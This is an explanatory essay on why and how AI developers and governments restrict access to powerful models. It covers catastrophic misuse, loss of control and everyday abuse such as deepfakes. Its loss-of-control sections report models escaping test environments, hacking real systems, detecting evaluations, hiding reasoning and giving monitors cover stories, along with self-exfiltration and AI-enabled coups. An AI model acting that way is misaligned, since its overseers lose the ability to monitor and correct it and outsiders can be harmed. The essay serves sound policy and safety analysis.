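# Arguments for restricting access to powerful AI: catastrophic risk, abuse and economic advantage

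## What does restricting access to an AI model involve?

Restricting access to an AI model means limiting who may use it, copy it or alter it, or what they may do with it. The practice became publicly disputed in 2019, when OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, held back the larger versions of its text-writing model GPT-2 and released them in steps over nine months. Many large companies have since offered their strongest models only through paid services or to a small group of partners, while other developers publish theirs for anyone to download.

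Developers and governments give three main reasons for restricting access to AI models. The gravest is the risk of catastrophe. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it kept the model from answering most biology questions, because skills useful for gene therapy could also help someone design a dangerous virus. A more everyday reason is abuse. OpenAI, for example, forbade customers to use its GPT-3 model for spam. The third reason is economic advantage. A company may leave training details out of its technical papers so that competitors cannot copy its model.

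### Files and services

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output (Brammer, 2023, *How Does Access Impact Risk?*). Anyone with the file, some supporting code and a powerful enough computer can run the model and change it.

If a developer lets anyone download a model's weights, the model is open-weight. The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's own machines, and outsiders can use it only through a service such as a chat app or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive its answers. The term "open source" is used more loosely. Meta applied it to LLaMA 2 even though, as Brammer points out, the model's licence barred people from using it to train other models.

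A developer keeps more control over a model by hosting it as a service than by releasing it as a file. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) observes that a model is both information, which people can copy and pass on, and a tool, which people can use without seeing how it works. He compares sharing a model as a tool to giving someone a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. A developer who shares the file cannot take it back, which matters because nobody forecasts the effects of a new technology very well, and recipients can pass it to people the developer would have refused. A developer who hosts the model can require users to log in, monitor what they do, cap the number of their requests, shut out those who break the rules, and remove a capability that turns out to be dangerous.

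Anthropic used several of these powers within months of the Fable 5 launch. It temporarily suspended all access to the model. In September, it loosened the filters to interrupt 85% fewer medical and biology questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A developer that had published the weights could have done neither, because the old copies would have kept working even if it had released a corrected version.

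Shevlane called this arrangement structured access. People use a model through a controlled interface but cannot copy or modify it. This requires two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. They can be part of the software, such as a filter, or a procedure, such as vetting customers. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from removing the use controls or building a version without them. Otherwise, a user could retrain the model to comply with requests it had been trained to refuse. In principle, a developer can build both sets into software that runs on the user's own computer, for example by encrypting the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key. Shevlane thought this would be difficult and regarded a hosted service as the natural form of structured access.

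### The ladder of access

There are several options between keeping a model secret and letting anyone download it. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable, and fully open, where the developer also publishes the training data and code. She mainly argued that each level trades one danger for another, because more openness makes outside research and auditing easier but misuse harder to control, while more closure concentrates power in the few organisations rich enough to build such systems. Five levels are enough to show what a developer can still prevent.

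At the most restricted level, only the developer's own staff use the model, and the public may not know that it exists. The developer can prevent all outside use as long as nobody steals the weights. Anthropic moved towards this level in November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Restricting a model to staff does much less to prevent harm that begins inside the company. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of their own safety work and oversight. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), treats the risk of losing control of a model as depending on how carefully its developers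 train and inspect it, and only partly on whether they are willing to hold it back.

At the next level, the developer admits chosen partners. Trusted access is the current name for giving vetted users capabilities that the developer withholds from everyone else. OpenAI began such a programme for computer security in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). By April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams once they passed verification checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The developer can turn applicants away, monitor those it accepts and cancel their access, but it cannot be sure who is using an account. Solaiman mentions partners who share a password or a screen, and OpenAI now requires its most privileged users to use phishing-resistant logins.

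All this assumes that the partners use a hosted model. Vetting people and then sending them the model's weights is a far weaker restriction. In February 2023, Meta offered the first LLaMA to researchers it approved case by case. The weights were circulating online about a week after Meta began taking requests.

The third step is an API open to paying customers and protected by refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. The developer no longer chooses each user and relies instead on catching bad requests. With Fable 5, for example, separate AI systems called classifiers check the traffic for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model answers instead, and the user is told. According to Anthropic, this affects under 5% of sessions. Anthropic also keeps all traffic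 for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests. The developer can therefore prevent most casual misuse and all direct tampering with the weights, but skilled and patient attackers are harder to stop. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak (a trick that gets any kind of request past the filters) in over 1,000 hours of a bug bounty, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thinks complete prevention is probably impossible and aims to make such attacks slow and costly enough to detect.

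A public app comes next because it reaches the most people while the developer still holds the weights. Solaiman instead put hosted apps below APIs, because her order follows what a user can do. An app usually allows little beyond typing a question and reading the answer, whereas an API lets customers automate requests and sometimes adjust the model. The developer of an app keeps the powers it had with the API and also designs the whole interface, but it has a much larger and less identifiable group of users to monitor.

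A developer that releases a model's weights for download gives up nearly all of this control. It can test the model, leave dangerous material out of the training data and attach a licence before publication, but afterwards it cannot see who runs the model or stop them. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a proposal for regulators to ration access to the strongest systems, cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. They add that a safety test of the published model therefore gives regulators little information about the altered copies that follow. Their case is openly partisan, but this part of it is hard to dispute, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also describes the spread of risk from released weights as international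 and irreversible. The remaining obstacle is that the largest models need more computing power than most people own.

In a staged release, a developer releases a model to more users, or in larger versions, step by step while watching for harm. OpenAI released GPT-2 in increasingly large versions. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of security partners, and in June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. OpenAI could not take back the GPT-2 files once it had released them, whereas Anthropic kept the weights of its models and could still withdraw access. Shevlane declined to count GPT-2 as structured access, because model size is a very imprecise way to control use and because nothing stopped users from modifying the versions they had.

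Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, object that a single spectrum of access, such as the ladder, suggests benefits and risks rise evenly from one end to the other. They want decision-makers to ask which part of a model to share, what people may do with it, and which group gets it. An auditor, for example, might need to inspect the weights of a model that the public can only chat with. *Beyond Release* (2025) argues that people also need resources and a usable interface to access a model in practice, so a free download that requires many specialised chips may reach fewer people than a cheap app.

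### Four things to restrict

A developer who restricts a model may be restricting its weights, its use, particular capabilities within it, or the published knowledge of how to make it. A developer can restrict one of these without restricting the others. Withholding the weights stops people from copying or altering the model, but does not by itself stop them from asking it for help with a fraud. Restrictions on use address that kind of misuse. For example, OpenAI sorted the uses of GPT-3 into those it considered generally safe, such as pulling keywords out of a passage, those it banned, and those it judged case by case, such as writing social media posts.

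Restrictions on capabilities are narrower, and they have become the favoured method for the strongest models. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to vetted partners, is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a third arrangement for selected biologists, which removes the biology and chemistry filters but keeps the hacking filters. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a comparable scheme. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write a demonstration attack on a publicly known software flaw. If the user is a verified defender, it writes the code but will not run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which a smaller group can use under stricter checks, does both. OpenAI trained this version mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much better at hacking than the ordinary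 one.

Knowledge is the hardest to compare with the others because it consists of papers, training code and settings, which don't give anyone a working model but make it quicker to build one. According to Brammer, a technical paper most helps people who are skilled enough to apply its method but not to have found it themselves. Solaiman lists competition, intellectual property and misuse among the reasons developers give for withholding such details. An outsider who sees only that a paper omits them cannot tell which reason applied.

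### Who restricts

Most of the restrictions described so far are decisions developers make about their own products. Governments can also restrict access by forbidding a release, setting conditions for it, or using export controls, which limit what companies may send abroad. A company can restrict access only to its own model, and a competitor may publish a similar one the next month. A law binds every developer within a country's jurisdiction, but none outside it.

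The two overlap in practice. Anthropic stated that it would widen access to Mythos 5 "in consultation with the US government", so it is unclear how much say the company has in choosing partners. Shevlane expected and welcomed such mixtures. He conceded that structured access gives power to developers with something to sell, and suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the terms, much as the law bars shops from selling alcohol to children. Toh and Jain want an independent body to assign the levels of access, because nobody outside the developers verifies how they classify their own models, and statutory thresholds are slow and coarse.

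### Reason, motive and effect

A stated reason is the justification a developer or government gives for a restriction. A motive is what actually led it to act. An effect is what the restriction changes. People who argue about access often treat evidence about one of these as proof of another.

There can be a good reason for a restriction even if the motive is selfish and the restriction doesn't prevent the harm. Suppose a company builds a program that can imitate anyone's voice from a short recording. It sells access through an API but refuses to publish the weights, explaining that criminals could use the program to call people in a relative's voice and ask for money. This is a good reason, because such fraud does real harm and a company that hosts the program can watch for it. But the directors cared only about stopping a rival from building a cheaper product on their work. An equally good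 program has also been free to download for a year, so criminals use that one and the number of frauds stays the same.

If the free program in the story did not exist, the directors would be just as selfish, but their restriction might spare many people from being robbed. Exposing their motive would therefore not show that the company should publish. The two versions of the story differ in marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with existing tools.

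Developers can have more than one reason for restricting a model. Shevlane reports that OpenAI kept GPT-3 behind an API partly for commercial reasons and partly for fear of mass-produced disinformation. He also describes a well-meant restriction that was easy to get around. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text, but users could find substitute code online.

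## Can catastrophic risk justify restricting access?

People who would restrict AI models because of catastrophic risk are relying on a forecast. No pandemic has yet come from a virus that someone made with AI, and no model has permanently escaped human control, so there are no past disasters to count. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A model has, or soon will have, a capability that could contribute to mass death or to humans losing control of AI.
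2. Wider access to the model makes such a catastrophe more likely.
3. Nobody can undo the release.
4. Society cannot improve its defences fast enough to cancel out the added danger.
5. Developers or governments should therefore limit access in advance.

The third premise is true of published weights but only partly true of a hosted model, because the developer can switch the model off but cannot take back advice it has already given. The argument is therefore much stronger against publishing weights than against selling access through an API. It also needs a premise that compares the expected harm of the release with its benefits.

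The argument has two versions. In the misuse version, a person uses the model to cause a catastrophe, for example by making a pathogen. In the loss-of-control version, the model acts in ways its developers did not intend and cannot stop. Keeping a model inside the company that developed it protects against most misuse by outsiders but removes only part of the risk of losing control.

### When a person is the danger

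In 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, who wanted to bring about the end of the world, released poison on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) use the attack to show that some people would cause a catastrophe if they could. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and technology to create new pathogens. They think AI assistants could increase that number by orders of magnitude, which would also increase the risk.

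That last step overlooks that most people who gained the skill would not want to use it. The risk depends on how many would-be killers currently fail for lack of knowledge. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, by the safety researcher Greenblatt (2025), estimates how many people such models might kill. In response, a reader brought up a contest in which the security expert Bruce Schneier had asked for cheap and damaging terrorist plots. Entrants thought of many, but terrorists do not seem to carry out such attacks. Greenblatt agreed that the shortage of potential bioterrorists substantially reduces the risk. But his estimate requires only a few slightly competent attempts, and he did not think anyone could be confident that there would be none.

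Biology dominates this debate largely because of the fourth premise. An infection can spread around the world before anyone has an effective defence, which gives the attacker the advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection. They also worry that if several research groups hold a dangerous model and only one thinks the benefits of publishing outweigh the risks, that group decides for everyone. This is a reason for binding rules, since voluntary restraint fails if even one developer disagrees.

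In a submission to the US Department of Commerce, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), which studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, pointed out that users keep finding new ways to get more out of a model after its release, through better prompts, extra software or further training. A model could therefore pass every safety test, be released as a free download and become dangerous a year later. MIRI thought the models of March 2024 were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe and mainly wanted to set a precedent for stronger ones. Seger and colleagues had similarly argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some models likely to appear soon might be too dangerous to publish, and that developers should look for other ways to provide the benefits of openness, such as giving selected researchers and auditors deeper access.

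### What a release adds

A capability can be dangerous without its release making much difference. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) challenges the second premise on these grounds. Under its central test, people who call an open model dangerous must show its marginal risk compared with existing tools such as search engines, textbooks and closed models. The comparison also has to include existing defences. If a model explains how to order a dangerous piece of DNA but the supplier would refuse the order, the explanation adds little risk. The paper found that, for most kinds of misuse, there was too little research to say how large the marginal risk was.

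Marginal risk can be weighed against the benefit of an open release. If B is the benefit, C is the cost of the catastrophe, and p is the probability of catastrophe that the release adds, then the release does more harm than good in expectation when p × C is greater than B. The break-even probability is therefore B divided by C. Suppose, for illustration, that the release is worth $10 billion and the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The break-even probability is then 0.1%. If the release added 0.2 percentage points, the expected loss would be $20 billion, twice the benefit.

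A probability of one in a thousand is too small for any experiment to measure directly, so defenders of the release cannot prove that the risk is lower. But the calculation is only as reliable as the evidence for p, and it is easy to abuse. Raising the cost of the catastrophe to $100 trillion lowers the break-even probability to 0.01%, and entering human extinction can make almost any technology look unacceptable.

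Restricting access achieves less if another developer will publish an equally good model in six months anyway, because releasing now then adds only six months of risk and benefit. Suppose that the $10 billion benefit and the 0.2% risk each cover one year and accrue evenly. Releasing now adds a 0.1% risk, an expected loss of $10 billion, in return for $5 billion of benefit. Holding the model back is still better, but it saves only $5 billion instead of $10 billion, and nothing in later years. A restriction that is expensive to enforce might no longer be worthwhile.

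The benefits and risks of release need not shrink by the same proportion. If the full $10 billion comes from being first, perhaps because businesses build on whichever good open model appears earliest, the break-even point doubles to 0.2% a year and the benefits of release just equal the expected harm. On the other hand, six months might be long enough for governments to make DNA suppliers check their customers. The delay would then cover the most dangerous period and be worth more than an ordinary six months. The expectation that others will publish anyway can also be self-fulfilling, if every developer publishes because of it.

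Greenblatt guessed that releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than keeping equally capable models closed under good safeguards. Most of those deaths would come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, somewhat more than 0.1% a year by his estimate. He took COVID-19 to have killed around 30 million people, so an extra 0.1% would give 30,000 deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the added chance would have to be closer to 0.3%, or the pandemics worse than COVID-19. He called the estimate quite uncertain.

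If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, 100,000 deaths a year cost $100 billion to $1 trillion annually. To offset that, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than offering the same model as a service would. Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary benefits were that large. He still advised people who worry most about AI takeover not to campaign against such releases, for reasons that are part of the loss-of-control version of the argument.

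### Do models help novices with biology?

Most of the evidence on p concerns novices, because a model that can replace years of training would increase the number of possible attackers. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. But this result does not show that the model can help a beginner do the work.

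When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's own trials, in which novices tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon and did notably better with the model. Such trials had typically involved only eight to ten people, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The safeguards were therefore a precaution, as Anthropic had not proved that Opus 4 would enable an attack.

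Zhang and colleagues ran a larger study of biology tasks that people can do at a computer. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. Another 47, who could program and had science or engineering backgrounds, typically each worked on one long coding problem, with or without AI. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts who had used only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often scored higher on their own than when novices used them.

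The samples were still small, and participants knew whether they had AI, which could have affected how hard they tried. The larger limitation is that participants did no laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and had to choose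 their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The tasks modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The main test was whether participants could complete three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the models made no detectable difference on this test.

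AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance overall, but met it among participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked across four of the tasks, more of the AI group than the internet group reached that step. In an analysis they added after seeing the results, they estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Both groups nevertheless named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

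Only nine people finished the core tasks, so this null result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The result does count against the idea that any student with a chatbot could make a virus in 2025, because 94% of participants failed after eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory.

The models have also changed since. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They report that the models frequently gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA, and that a 2026 model got the same recommendations right. The 2025 participants were therefore struggling with bad instructions as well as inexperience. Novices might still fail with better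 instructions, but a trial of mid-2025 models cannot show that they would.

People disagree about whether inexperience is enough of a barrier without bad advice. Scientists often say that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire only by practice. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio to argue that the need for such knowledge offers weak protection, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. This is an expert judgement, and the failure rate in the Active Site trial is some evidence against it, although an attacker could practise for much longer than the trial's eight weeks.

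Trained scientists may also be more important to watch than novices. *Anthropic report*, by the physician Gounder (2026), recounts five cases that Anthropic described in September 2026. In each, scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons, and Anthropic blocked the chats. The cases do not show that any of the scientists meant harm, and trained people might have done the same work without AI. But a developer that had published its model's weights would not have known about the cases.

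The marginal risk of open models also depends on how well closed models are safeguarded. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information out of closed models despite their safeguards. An equally capable open-weight model would have added little to what people could already get from those models. As filters like those on Claude Fable 5 make closed models harder to misuse, an equally capable open model adds more risk.

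These studies support a precaution against publishing the weights of models much stronger than those of 2025, but they do not provide a number for the break-even sum. The computer-based results show that models can supply knowledge that novices lack, although the laboratory results show that this knowledge was rarely enough in 2025. Nobody has published a trial of the same size with the models of late 2026.

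### When the model is the danger

The misuse version assumes that the model does what its user wants. In the loss-of-control version, the capability in the first premise is the model's ability to act on its own against its developers' wishes, so access raises the risk even when no user has bad intentions. One example is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its weights to a machine where nobody can monitor it. MIRI argued that the leading developers might eventually learn to prevent this, but if they published the weights, smaller or more careless operators would run the same model without the same precautions.

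Testing whether a model might act on its own is harder than testing whether people could misuse it. An evaluator can check for misuse by trying to get dangerous help from the model, but a model that might act on its own can detect that it is being tested and behave differently. MIRI cited an early sign of such awareness in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and so wanted separate evaluations for the two dangers.

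Restricting access keeps a model away from careless outsiders, but the developer still runs it, usually before anyone else and with fewer restrictions. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal testing environments and in some cases hacked into real systems while pursuing an objective. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that unreleased models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A ban on public release would not have prevented that break-in, because the public did not have access to the models involved.

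These incidents also undermine an argument against licensing AI models. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) reasons that a model cannot cause harm unless someone uses it, so developing one "cannot be a harmful activity". A company that tests a model is using it, but testing is also part of development, and these tests harmed outsiders before there was any release to regulate.

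Openness may even reduce the risk of losing control of AI. This is why Greenblatt refused to campaign against open models, although he expected them to cause 100,000 deaths a year. With the weights, researchers outside the companies can retrain a model and study its internal workings, and the public gets a better idea of what AI can do. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and thought AI might kill perhaps 20% of humanity in expectation, or 1.6 billion of eight billion people. Five years of open models would kill 500,000 at his estimated rate. On these figures, openness would prevent as many deaths as it caused if it reduced the 1.6 billion expected deaths by about a thirtieth of one percent.

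The argument is weakest on whether releasing more open models would reduce the danger at all. One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and mostly worked with much smaller ones, which are less useful to terrorists. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit to safety was quite uncertain and that further open models might basically not matter. He also thought the benefit would be much smaller if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their closed models.

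His tolerance also had limits, since he expected open weights to become harmful once models could speed up progress in AI methods by about half, or could survive and copy themselves without human help. By November 2026, Mills' sources at Anthropic and OpenAI were describing unreleased models that had made rapid advances in AI research and were difficult to contain in tests. If open models reach the same level, his reasoning would support keeping their weights private.

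### Defenders and the concentration of power

Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, also challenges the fourth premise. He argues that most people are not criminals, and that if everyone had the best models, far more experts would be looking for threats and ways to stop them. Open-source software has worked this way for decades, with outsiders finding and fixing flaws that the original programmers missed.

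The comparison is weaker in biology, where finding a weakness does not fix it. Howard concedes that if desktop DNA printers proved able to make a dangerous pathogen, securing them all would be a big job, though a smaller and less intrusive one than restricting the world's computers. Greenblatt thought that strict checks on DNA orders and the people who place them could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs, but not from models that help invent new weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned that desktop machines might let attackers avoid these checks.

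If such checks work, society has less need to restrict models, and the fourth premise fails. But these checks work equally well whether the model is open or closed, and people who design defences can often use a hosted model. Howard's reply is therefore a good reason to give defenders strong models, but a weaker one for giving everyone the weights.

Howard's other objection is that restriction creates a catastrophic risk of its own, so someone could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion. People inside an AI company can use the full model, while everyone else gets a limited service. Howard argued that if AI becomes extremely powerful, the few groups with full access could become more powerful than any state. Anyone else who wanted power would have to train a model, steal one or get a job where they could control one. He feared that licensing would make this permanent by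 requiring newcomers to ask permission before competing.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how advanced AI could help someone seize power. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would no longer need their consent. He could order AI systems to be loyal to him, someone could secretly build such loyalty into them during training, or a small group could exploit capabilities that nobody else had. Keeping the best models inside one company makes the last of these easier.

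The break-even calculation can include this danger. Suppose, again only for illustration, that restricting the model adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of a power grab that would also cost $10 trillion. That adds an expected cost of $5 billion to the $10 billion that people lose by not having the model. Restriction would then be the better choice only if releasing the model added more than 0.15 percentage points to the probability of a catastrophe, instead of 0.1. Nobody has measured the risk of a power grab any better than the risk of a pandemic, so anyone who takes a tiny probability of one seriously has no good reason to ignore the other.

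Publishing the weights would only partly correct the imbalance, because a company with vast data centres could still run far more copies of the model than its critics. Davidson and his colleagues favour more targeted protections, such as auditing models for hidden loyalties and sharing strong capabilities among several independent parties. These measures would also preserve much of the protection against misuse. Their argument is a strong objection to letting one company keep its best model to itself, but a much weaker objection to structured access under outside supervision.

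### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. CyberScoop quotes him as saying that these "were not yet at the standard" the company believed more capable models require. Amodei holds that whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. If so, the risk of misuse justifies restricting access only until the classifiers are good enough. But classifiers on Anthropic's servers can't protect weights that people have already downloaded, so better classifiers would not make it safe to publish a model's weights.

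Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. It had postponed pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main aims were to secure the weights against theft and improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. The six weeks refer to the training delay, although CyberScoop applied them to the release. The pause on release depends on the classifiers and has no fixed end.

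Amodei said no security incident had prompted the training delay. He also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. The wait is short, but it restricts the company's own staff, whom a ban on public release would not affect.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Amodei had described the delays as costly, but investors evidently did not think they made the company worth less. Their reaction was an effect of the announcement, so it is little evidence of Anthropic's motive for the pause. Whether the company's stated reason holds up depends on the quality of its classifiers. Outsiders may eventually judge that better,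 because Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models.

Some employees at AI companies doubt that limiting these models to internal use is enough. Less than a week before the announcement, Mills reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some thought the technical problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or produced a cover story for the humans monitoring them.

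Keeping such models internal would stop outsiders from using them to plan an attack, but it wouldn't stop a model from deceiving the company's own monitors, and employees might keep giving that model important work. An Anthropic spokesperson conceded, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

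Under one proposal, companies would keep their strongest models to themselves and offer outsiders products for business, science and mathematics that draw on them. Customers would get some of the benefits without general access. But the company would then have the exclusive capabilities that worry Davidson and his colleagues, and fewer outsiders could notice if something went wrong. Several employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety, which could happen even if the company kept the model internal.

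Stopping training would prevent the creation of models that are dangerous from the moment they exist, at least at the companies that stopped. Amodei rejects a general halt as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes that Anthropic can build it safely. He writes that the company would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

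## Can restricting access prevent harassment and everyday abuse?

The case for restricting AI models because of everyday abuse rests on harm that is already happening. People use them to create fake nude images of classmates and colleagues from photographs and to make strangers' voices say vile things, and researchers can count some of this abuse. The victims are specific individuals, most of them women. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites interviews with 75 people about sexual images made or shared without consent, which found isolation, broken relationships and a sense of existential threat.

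Imperfect restrictions are also more useful against everyday abuse than against catastrophe. A filter that stops nine out of ten people who want a fake nude of someone they know may spare nine victims, but if it stops nine out of ten people trying to make a pandemic virus, the tenth can still start the pandemic.

Whether restricting access prevents abuse depends on how many of the people it blocks find another tool. Suppose 1,000 people a month try to make an abusive sexual image with an app, and a new barrier stops 600 of them. The barrier prevents 300 cases if half of those 600 give up, but none if they all find another tool. Free tools for making sexual images are easy to download, so most of the disagreement is about how many people would bother to switch.

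### What each barrier does to a harasser

A waiting list mostly delays harassers. It doesn't distinguish them from other applicants, but it keeps out people acting on impulse and lets the developer repair its filters while there are few users. Requiring payment, even a few dollars a month, links the account to a card and makes it expensive to keep opening new ones. An identity check ties the account to a legal name. Payment and identity checks deter people who expect the company to look at what they make and act on it, but they don't stop anyone from typing an abusive request, and they do little against someone with a stolen card.

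A developer can address abuse directly by refusing requests that involve uploaded photographs of real faces, the names of well-known people, or anything sexual. Blocking well-known names protects celebrities but not a harasser's neighbour. Blocking photographs of real faces protects the neighbour too, but it also stops parents from editing their own holiday pictures. Blocking sexual images still lets someone fake a photograph of a colleague at a neo-Nazi rally.

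A developer can ask for proof of consent before its software clones a voice. In a lax version, the user only ticks a box to confirm that the speaker agreed. In a strict version, the speaker reads out a sentence that the software has just chosen, and the software compares the recording with the voice sample. This stops someone who has only clips from the victim's videos, unless they can fake the sentence with another program.

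Account bans come after the harm, and how well they work depends on the sign-up process. Someone banned from a free, anonymous service can return within minutes under a new email address. A paid or verified account is harder to replace.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

On 6 April 2022, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which made pictures from written descriptions, and admitted people from a waiting list. It had removed explicit images from the training data. Its filters rejected sexual requests, uploads of realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures. In July, OpenAI began inviting a million people from the list. In September, it let users upload and edit faces again, saying that its filters had improved, and on 28 September it dropped the waiting list. By then, more than 1.5 million people were making over two million images a day.

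Meanwhile, on 22 August, the London company Stability AI had published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a comparable model that ran on a good home computer. Users could switch off its filter for sexual images in the code, and its licence forbade harmful uses but was hard to enforce against anonymous users. People could also retrain the model on pictures of a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable variants of Stable Diffusion and a later open model, Flux, that imitated specific people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the variants depicted women. Making one took as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes.

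OpenAI's restrictions kept its own product from becoming this kind of tool, but after August they had little effect on what people made elsewhere. The download figures don't measure how many abusive images people made, and some of the variants may have had innocent uses. But the variants were tailored in a way that a hosted service can refuse to allow and Stability AI could no longer prevent.

### ElevenLabs

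ElevenLabs, a start-up that sells synthetic speech, released a public test version of its voice-cloning tool in January 2023. Users could upload a short recording of a voice and get a synthetic copy. Within days, users of the anonymous forum 4chan were posting clips of cloned celebrity voices reading racist and violent text. In one clip, an imitation of the actor Emma Watson read from *Mein Kampf*.

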